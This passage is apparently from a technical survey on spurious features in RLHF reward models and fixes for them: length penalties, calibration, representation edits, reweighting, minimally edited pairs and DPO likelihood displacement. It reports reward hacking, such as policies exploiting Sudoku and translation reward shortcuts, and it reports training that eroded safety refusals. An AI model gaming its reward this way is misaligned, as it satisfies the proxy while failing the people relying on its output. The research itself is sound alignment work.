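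Other experiments by Tien and colleagues resemble the noisy reading of quality in the worked example. When they left the food out of the reward model's input, the policy trained on that model brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the input included the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted input succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information wasn't needed to do the task. In itch scratching, more data and a larger reward model did not help, but giving the model an explicit signal for a completed scratch greatly improved performance.

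They also found that errors in the labels made policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. In the linear model, flipping a random tenth of the labels would shrink all the weights by the same factor, leaving their proportions unchanged. The errors did more damage than that, which suggests that limited data or the network's complexity mattered too. The reward models were small networks, and simulated robots can explore extremes that have no obvious counterpart in text.

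Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues found the same failure in models that generate sequences (*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, 2022). They trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids when given the first part. They had trained the reward function on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 invalid ones, labelled individually rather than in pairs. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, the last row contained a repeated number, so a function that checked only that row would classify nearly every grid correctly.

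The trained reward function was 99.9% accurate on test data. But during the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, 92.8% of the outputs with no repeat in the last row were invalid, and these invalid outputs received an average reward of 0.983 out of 1. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so they contained too few counterexamples to expose the shortcut, while the policy produced more than 120,000.

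A very small share of wrong labels can have the same effect. In another version, Pang and colleagues marked 500 invalid grids as valid in a dataset of a million, so 0.1% of the grids marked valid were wrong. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The reward function was 99.3% accurate on test data but accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids marked valid, including the 500 wrong ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time, so reinforcement learning had amplified the error.

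Pang and colleagues designed these Sudoku experiments to show that such failures can happen, so the results don't indicate how common the failures are. Their translation experiment used real annotations, in which experts had marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations. In that data, 98.3% of the ellipses lay outside any marked error. A translation model trained on the resulting reward put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations and scored lower than before on a standard measure of translation quality.

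Models from other runs overused different expressions. One inserted "conduct", a word that made up only 0.01% of the annotated text, and wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. Another overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that if a developer suppressed one such expression, the model would start using others, perhaps harder to notice.

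## Does penalising one known difference, such as length, solve the problem?

The most common remedy for spurious features is to pick a known one, usually length, and remove the reward for it. Pang and colleagues were suspicious of suppressing single expressions, and the same suspicion applies here. Such corrections do shorten answers, but some overshoot and leave a reward model that gives shorter answers higher scores. In one experiment, a length penalty made a language model less accurate on factual questions.

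### A length term in the loss

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. Park and colleagues (2024) brought this idea to DPO in a method called R-DPO. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the ideal R-DPO policy is the one that reinforcement learning would produce from the reward $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response. Repeating the DPO derivation with that reward gives the loss

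$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right].$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, it starts training with a margin of 1 over the rejected response, and the pair's influence on the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the margin starts at $-1$ and the influence rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen.

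Recent models still need some correction for length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, had two reward models label responses by a Llama and a Gemma model, then trained each language model with DPO on its own labelled responses. Average answer length grew by 11% to 28%. When they subtracted 0.001 points per character from one reward model's scores, Llama's answers ended up 20% shorter than before DPO. Its length-controlled win rate was 44.5%, up from 37.5% with the uncorrected labels, but its ordinary win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the lost text was useful to readers.

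SamPO (Lu and colleagues, 2024) changes how DPO adds up the implicit reward. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. If training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 300-token response gets an implicit reward $2\beta$ higher than a 100-token one only because it is longer. SamPO samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one has and compares the two sums, which removes the difference in this example. This corrects the effect of length on DPO's sum, but if the judges liked long answers, the policy can still learn that preference from the labels.

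### Learning how much of the score comes from length

A fixed penalty requires someone to choose $\alpha$. ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a reward model with two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Their sum has to predict the labels, and an extra loss pushes everything related to length into the second output:

$$L_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r_L, |y|),$$

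where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. After training, developers discard $r_L$ and use only $r_Q$.

Zero correlation doesn't guarantee that a score ignores length. A score that peaks at 200 words and is equally low at 100 and 300 can have no correlation with length at all. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, address this with FiMi-RM, which learns the shape of the bias. They first train an ordinary reward model. A small network $f$ then sees only the length of each response and learns to produce outputs that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. Finally, the two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time. The small network keeps refitting the curve, and the reward model minimises

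$$L_{\text{RM}} + \big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\, f(|y|)\big)\big|.$$

If no function $f$ of length correlates with the scores, the average score must be the same at every length. This is a stronger condition than ODIN's.

The network's learned curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes dips. A per-token penalty that suits short answers would therefore be too harsh on long ones. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic's HH data. The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, including those from using each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO.

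| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, rejected response longer | Overall accuracy | Length-controlled win rate after DPO | Average tokens after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 174 |

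FiMi-RM narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8 with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The policy trained with it also scored highest on the MT-Bench and IFEval benchmarks, so its shorter answers probably didn't just leave out useful content. However, the win rates differ by a few points and have no error bars, and on a Gemma model FiMi-RM led ODIN by only 1.5 points after DPO.

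### A trend across prompts is not a preference within one

It is also possible to correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is a true score plus a bias that depends only on length. They collect scored responses to many prompts and estimate the typical score at each length, $\hat r(|y|)$, by fitting a weighted straight line to responses of similar length. The corrected lead of one response over another is

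$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat r(|y_1|) - \hat r(|y_2|)\big].$$

The calculation takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses. Across 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a fixed penalty. The effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2.

The method assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. When longer answers are better, as Bu and colleagues argued they sometimes are, it also removes some of the reward for quality. It can also overcorrect. When Shinoda and colleagues applied it to FsfairX, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both kinds of pair, so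 the correction had replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

Subtracting a length trend fitted by regression can create a bias against longer answers if the regression pools different prompts. Suppose a simple question has answers of 50 and 60 words that both score 1, and a hard question has answers of 200 and 210 words that both score 4. Length doesn't affect the reward model's scores within either prompt, but the pooled trend is 0.02 points per word, so subtracting it puts the longer answer to each question 0.2 points below the shorter one. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so the pooled trend can partly reflect arbitrary offsets between prompts.

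*Reward Bias Substitution* documents the discrepancy in five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 responses per prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average magnitude of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, where the choice is made, the average magnitude rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For one small Skywork model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after calibration, and the accuracy of one model's selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The correction used a default strength that was not tuned for each model, so the test may understate what calibration can do.

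### When length is part of the request

All these methods treat length as something to remove, but a user may ask for a specific length, such as 50 or 500 words. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) want the reward model to distinguish an answer's quality from whether it meets a length requirement.

Six ordinary reward models made little use of the prompt. When every prompt was replaced with the words "empty prompt", they still picked the same response in 88–92% of pairs, and their accuracy barely changed. Chosen responses were longer in 60% of the pairs, so a preference for length would explain much of this result, although some answers are recognisably better written whatever the question.

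Their remedy, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, adds comparisons in which the response stays the same and the prompt changes:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)\big).$$

For example, an 80-word answer should score higher under a prompt that allows 100 words than under one that allows 50. The answer is the same length in both cases, so any bonus for length alone cancels, and the reward model can learn from these comparisons only by relating length to the request. Cai and colleagues report that the method reduces length bias and improves compliance with length instructions, both in reward models and in a version of DPO. The method suits length because a program can write a length requirement and check whether an answer meets it. Tone or truthfulness would be harder to handle this way.

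### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues intervene inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, the model represents the response as a list of numbers, $h$. To find a direction for length, they average $h$ over long correct answers and over short correct answers to the same questions, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction $p$, they then remove it from every response:

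$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, two responses that differ only along $p$ receive the same score.

Removing the direction associated with a bias worked well for three biases. In mathematics, removing the length direction reduced both the DeBERTa model's bias towards long answers and the newer models' bias against them. A second direction separated answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure" from direct ones. Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Afterwards, each model scored direct answers higher on the questions it could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on the others. Removing the direction for the order of answer options reduced that bias in three of the five models.

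The length correction seems to have small side effects. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, although the formal test counted a loss of up to 5 points as acceptable. When the reward models selected the best of 64 answers, the correction improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models. For that test, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from general instructions rather than reusing the one from mathematics, so a single direction may not work everywhere.

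Fein and colleagues found that reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user was resistant to correction. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. Fein and colleagues also class a second bias as resistant, the tendency to score text higher or lower when it resembles a particular language model's writing. The correlations average about 0.1 in magnitude but reach 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

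Shinoda and colleagues instead edit individual neurons. They look for those whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fix each at its median value. This changed fewer than 2% of the neurons. Accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench rose by 1.9 points for one reward model and fell by 0.8 for another. Accuracy on easy pairs fell much less than under calibration, partly because the edit had so little effect. After DPO, one policy's answers were on average only 2% shorter than with the unedited reward model.

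### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, leave the reward model's design alone and change how much each training pair counts. They first estimate every pair's *susceptibility*, which is how much the loss on some test would change if that pair counted slightly more. To do this they sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model. If the copies that fit a pair well also do well on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, then giving the pair more weight should improve the hard score. For test $i$ and pair $j$ the estimate is

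$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the test, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. They then state the change they want, $d\mu$, and solve for the weights:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{+} d\mu\big)_j,$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is a generalised inverse of the matrix of susceptibilities. Their main target asks for a higher loss on easy pairs and a lower one on normal and hard pairs. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

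Retraining a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on about 74,500 reweighted pairs gave these accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, one target for all domains | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, separate targets by domain | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

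Wang and colleagues also tried weights based only on the difference in length. These weights overcorrected, making the reward model more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, and lowered its RewardBench 2 score much more than the susceptibility-based weights did. Susceptibilities therefore contain information about which pairs matter that word counts don't, although a pair's susceptibility-based weight is correlated with its length difference (−0.23).

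The first target also reduced accuracy on easy pairs involving harmless requests that a model should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed it by changing how training treated those pairs. The longer response is usually the right one in such pairs, and the style correction had weakened the model's learned preference for it. The gains were also uneven, with accuracy rising by 36 points on hard chat pairs but barely changing on hard code pairs.

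The headline gain comes partly from tuning on the benchmark used to measure it. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both for the losses that determined the weights and for the final score, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. The results show that they could use existing data to move a reward model towards a chosen target, but are weaker evidence that the model became better at judging new kinds of response.

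### A length penalty and its effect on confidence

A correction can work as intended on length and still change another feature of the answers. When Shinoda and colleagues applied a length penalty to one reward model, the policy trained on its labels used 0.66 exclamation marks per answer, up from 0.50 without the penalty. With calibration, it used 0.62. A second reward model showed no such rise, so this is only weak evidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes the general concern that when a developer removes the reward for one spurious feature, optimisation may shift to a correlated one.

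The paper's main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts. The method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100},$$

where $R$ is the score from a leading Skywork reward model. The researchers ran 600 training steps four times for each of three values of $\lambda$.

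| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
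| Share of right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and did not affect multiple-choice accuracy. But at the higher penalty setting, the model answered far fewer open questions correctly while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. None of this happened without the penalty, so in this set-up the penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the final TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

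The experiment doesn't establish why the length penalty made the model more overconfident. The proposed explanation is that reward models score confident answers higher, and that a model penalised for length cuts its hedges first. The experiment did not test whether the reward model's higher scores for confidence drove the change, or whether the penalised model refused more questions. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and falling accuracy, rather than bolder claims, accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. A penalty that outweighed the signal about quality might produce much the same pattern. Training the same model to be brief without a learned reward would help separate the two explanations.

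The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that measuring length doesn't reveal. Because it used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, it can't show how often this happens or whether larger models would suffer. The penalty also did not produce every bias associated with shorter replies. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This suggests that a length penalty might encourage flattery, but the model's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly in the training experiment.

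### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Most papers test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed from such a collection can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias to another feature or did harm, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because the policy will produce different responses, whose features may be related differently.

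A version of the paper's example has three features, each normally distributed with variance 1 in the starting model's responses: length, confidence and quality. The learned reward gives one point for each, and the correction removes the point for length. With $\beta = 1$, optimising the corrected reward instead of the original changes the policy's averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\,\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\,\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence}),$$

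where the covariances are those among the starting model's own responses. If its longer responses tend to be worse, with a covariance of −0.5, the correction raises average quality by 0.5. If they tend to be better, with a covariance of +0.5, it lowers quality by 0.5. The reward model, the correction and the test set are identical in both cases, so every score on the test set is identical too.

The paper defines substitution as any case in which true quality fails to improve and another spurious feature changes, in either direction. Calling a result substitution therefore doesn't by itself mean that a new bias has grown. In the paper's example, confidence falls. Reversing the sign of one covariance makes it rise instead, so the paper's argument still holds.

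The proof shows only that fixed tests can fail. In one study that the paper cites, reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they worked for best-of-N selection, and 0.61 with how well they worked for reinforcement learning. The proof also relies on a test set that differs from the starting model's output. A developer who tests on the starting model's own responses, and knows $\beta$, can reweight them to estimate what the optimised policy would do, unless that policy often produces responses that the starting model rarely produces.

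The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five made true quality worse in at least one setting, two of them only in the researchers' own retests. Another 12 reported better policies without tracking a stated list of other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on a policy's quality. None measured confidence in the policy's answers. The standard of evidence here is strict, so a method that fails it may still work.

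To meet the standard, a developer would optimise against both the original and the corrected reward, using best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, and compare the resulting answers. The comparison should cover true quality, as rated by a judge independent of the reward, and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. It should use two starting models from different families, because the example shows that the starting model alone can reverse the outcome. Developers should also report how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, because halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$.

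If quality falls, the paper recommends repeating the test with the correction at partial strength. If quality improves at a lower strength, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something useful along with the bias. The tests cover only the features that someone chose to measure, so a policy that passes the tests for length, confidence and sycophancy could still have learned some other bias.

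## Do pairs that differ by a small edit teach the intended difference?

A developer has to identify a spurious feature before penalising it. Another option is to keep unwanted differences out of the data by using *minimally edited pairs*, in which one response is a small revision of the other. These pairs leave fewer differences that could explain a label. But the best-known edits of this kind were larger than "minimal" suggests, and DPO can make both responses less likely when they are very similar.

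### Near misses

The idea is older than language models. Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, concerned programs that learn concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of blocks. His key device was the *near miss*, an arrangement that is not an arch but differs from one in a single respect. In the version taught in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, one near miss lacks the support relations between the blocks, and the learner concludes that an arch needs them. In another, blocks that should be apart are touching, and the learner concludes that they must not touch. The learner needs only one example to reach each conclusion, because only one difference can explain why the arrangement is not an arch.

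The same holds for feature differences. If only feature $k$ differs within a pair, the lead is $w_k\,\Delta\phi_k$, and the label is evidence about that weight alone. Training on pairs that differ only in correctness therefore doesn't teach a model to reward length. But such pairs also can't remove a reward for length that the model already has, as the prime-number example showed.

Winston's learner also had help that a language model lacks. Murdock (1997), summarising a later version of the work, stresses that the examples have to be carefully selected. The learner also described every arrangement with a fixed vocabulary of relations. A language model has no such vocabulary, so it could learn any of several differences from one small edit. If an editor changes "91 is prime" to "91 is not prime", the chosen response is correct but also contains "not", so a model could learn to prefer denials.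 To rule that out, the data need another pair in which the denial is wrong, such as one that prefers "97 is prime" to "97 is not prime".

### Revisions by a stronger model

In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues applied the idea to preference data with a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). The model they wanted to improve, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered a prompt, and its answer became the rejected response. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, then revised that answer to produce the chosen response.

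They built three other datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows how similar the two responses in a pair were in each dataset. Word overlap is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses, divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other.

| Dataset | Rejected response | Chosen response | Word overlap | Edit distance |
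|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's answer | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Worse of two Llama answers | Better of the two | 39.06% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Worse of two answers from other models | Better of the two | 18.05% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | Llama's answer | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | 24.35% | 1,607 |

The Stronger Preferred dataset is the important control because, as in CLAIR, a stronger model writes every chosen response. If CLAIR worked only because its chosen responses were better, Stronger Preferred should work too.

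D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each dataset with several losses. One of these, APO-zero, is their own and rewards the model separately for raising the chosen response's probability and for lowering the rejected one's. They tested the model on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama began at 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The next table gives the largest gain during training, in percentage points, for the June version and then the August one.

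| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | Imitating the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55, +5.05 | +7.65, +5.95 | +0.65, +2.70 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00, +5.20 | +4.65, +5.35 | +0.65, +4.20 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10, +4.30 | +0.80, +4.65 | −1.95, +2.85 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00, −3.10 | −1.70, −4.85 | +2.45, +5.05 |

Training Llama to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers improved it, but training it on the contrast between those answers and its own made it worse, so the answers themselves were not the problem. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the pairs differed in too many irrelevant ways, and that a contrastive loss can reinforce any difference between the responses, whether or not it is relevant. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo's wording had a low probability under Llama. But CLAIR's revisions also had a low probability at the start, and the probabilities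 moved in similar ways during training on the two datasets, so low probability alone is unlikely to account for the results.

The case for CLAIR over on-policy judge data is much weaker. With DPO, the judge data did better on both versions of the test. With APO-zero, CLAIR led by 3.0 points in June and 0.6 in August. Each score is the best of 18 checkpoints, selected on the test itself. The June test also has only 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. CLAIR's best model improved unevenly, rising from 34.3% to 49.2% on the June test's trivia questions but falling from 43.7% to 39.0% on its questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

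### How small the edits were

CLAIR's pairs were only slightly more similar than two answers sampled independently from Llama. Word overlap was 43%, compared with 39% for the independent samples. Turning a rejected response into its revision took about 1,100 character changes, 12% fewer than turning one independent sample into the other.

The reviser's instructions help to explain this. GPT-4 Turbo had to improve the answer with minimal changes and copy every part it did not correct, but it also had to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging. A revision that follows these instructions changes three qualities at once, and the preference label doesn't distinguish among them.

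In the paper's own example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer gives the number of restaurants in Paris as two in one place and three in another. Changing the two to a three would have fixed the error, but the revision also lengthens the answer from about 140 words to about 170, adds a percentage, drops a closing question to the user, and mentions Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on this pair could equally learn to count restaurants or to write promotional filler.

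The trained models' answers got longer, even though D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had discarded revisions that changed an answer's length too much. After DPO on CLAIR pairs, answers were an average of 966 characters longer, compared with 341 after DPO on the on-policy judge data. With APO-zero, the increases were similar for the two datasets, at 520 and 484 characters. The researchers suggest that a developer could instruct the reviser not to add length.

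### How both probabilities can fall

When the two responses are similar, DPO can also make both less likely, because its loss depends only on how the ratio between their probabilities changes. Suppose the starting model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.25, and training lowers these to 0.10 and 0.02. The chosen response is now a third as likely as before, but the rejected one has fallen to 8% of its earlier probability, so with $\beta = 1$ the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.22. The total probability of all other responses has risen from 0.45 to 0.88, and the pair provides no information about whether those responses are good.

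A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so if two responses differ by a small edit and share their first 50 tokens, those 50 terms cancel in the DPO loss. The model could therefore become much less likely to write that opening without changing the loss on the pair. Developers can add rewritten examples to reward-model data without this risk, because a reward model can raise one response's score without lowering another's.

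Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. They produced it with a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". The effect can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place.

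Their explanation starts with how a model picks its next word. It compares an internal vector with a vector for each word in its vocabulary, and the word's score is the dot product of the two. Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes the internal vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the word vectors have two components, the first standing for negation:

$$\text{No} = (3,\ 1), \qquad \text{Never} = (3,\ -1), \qquad \text{Yes} = (-3,\ 2).$$

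The subtraction gives $(0, 2)$, where the negation component is zero because both words share it. One step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 2 and lowers the score of "Never" by 2, as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 4, so a preference between two forms of denial ends up favouring assent.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

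$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - |H_w|^2.$$

"Unintentional Unalignment" trained models with DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted by CHES score, which measures how similar the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses are. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. With pairs grouped by edit distance instead, the chosen responses became more probable in almost every group. So a small edit distance is not in itself a warning sign. A pair that differs only in a "yes" or "no" may be safer for DPO than a pair in which one response completely rewords the other without changing its meaning.

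A longer rejected response tends to raise the CHES score, because the products of these internal vectors are nearly always positive. Discarding the high-scoring pairs would therefore leave a larger share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues normalise the score for length before using it as a filter.

Displacement can undo safety training. In one experiment, researchers sampled two answers from a model to each of a set of unsafe prompts and marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of these prompts, so over 70% of pairs contained two refusals, and a small reward model chose the better one. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores raised the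 refusal rate instead. None of these pairs came from editing, so the danger applies to any pair whose responses mean nearly the same thing.

### Holding up the chosen response

One remedy is to penalise the fall directly. Pal and colleagues (2024) proposed this in a method called DPO-Positive. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, who used it to train a Polish language model, give its loss as

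$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

The last term is zero unless the chosen response has become less probable since the start of training. Ociepa and colleagues set $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 2.5$. With those settings, if the chosen response's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the rejected response's falls from 0.25 to 0.02, the loss rises from 0.69 to 2.74, whereas the plain DPO loss would fall slightly. They say that the method's advantage over DPO is greatest when edit distances are small. Their model is weak evidence for that, since they discarded pairs whose quality scores were less than two points apart on a ten-point scale.

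D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the right direction depends on the data. Their APO-zero loss for a pair is

$$-\,\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. It suits chosen responses that are better than what the model already writes. For chosen responses that are worse, they designed a second loss, APO-down, which lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected one more. The results fit this account. APO-zero worked best on CLAIR, whose revisions came from a stronger model, and APO-down gave the best June result on the off-policy data, where weaker models had written about 80% of the chosen responses.

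APO-zero discourages displacement but does not prevent it. With $\beta = 1$, the same fall in both probabilities still improves its loss, from 0 to −0.18. A rise in the chosen response's probability would improve the loss more.

Two other papers respond by changing the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) scales down the rejected response's implicit reward, so that lowering that response's probability reduces the loss less. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds shortcomings in DPO-Positive and in DPO with an added term for imitating the chosen response, and proposes a loss that guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen response. When Razin and colleagues added an imitation term in training on their refusal data, it prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out similar pairs raised refusals more.

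Professional translators often correct machine translations before publication. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) uses these edits as preference data, treating the corrected version as chosen and the original as rejected. Asking people to compare two finished translations is less reliable, because each may be better in a different respect, whereas an editor sets out to improve the text. The edits were often small, and 57% of translations in the Russian training data needed no change, compared with 6% in the German data.

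They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, with IPO, a variant of DPO that trains the model toward a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses rather than an ever larger one. The scores below come from a neural measure of translation quality with a maximum of 100.

| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Preference loss only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
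| Imitating the post-edits | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preference loss plus an imitation term | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| Imitation first, then both | 97.6 | 94.8 |

Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the text it was given. Comparing a Russian translation with its corrected version provides almost no information about this failure, since both are translations of the right text. Training the model to imitate the corrected versions fixed the problem, and the preference loss then brought a small further improvement. Berger and colleagues relied on neural metrics because they saw no drop in quality when preference training lowered scores based on matching words.

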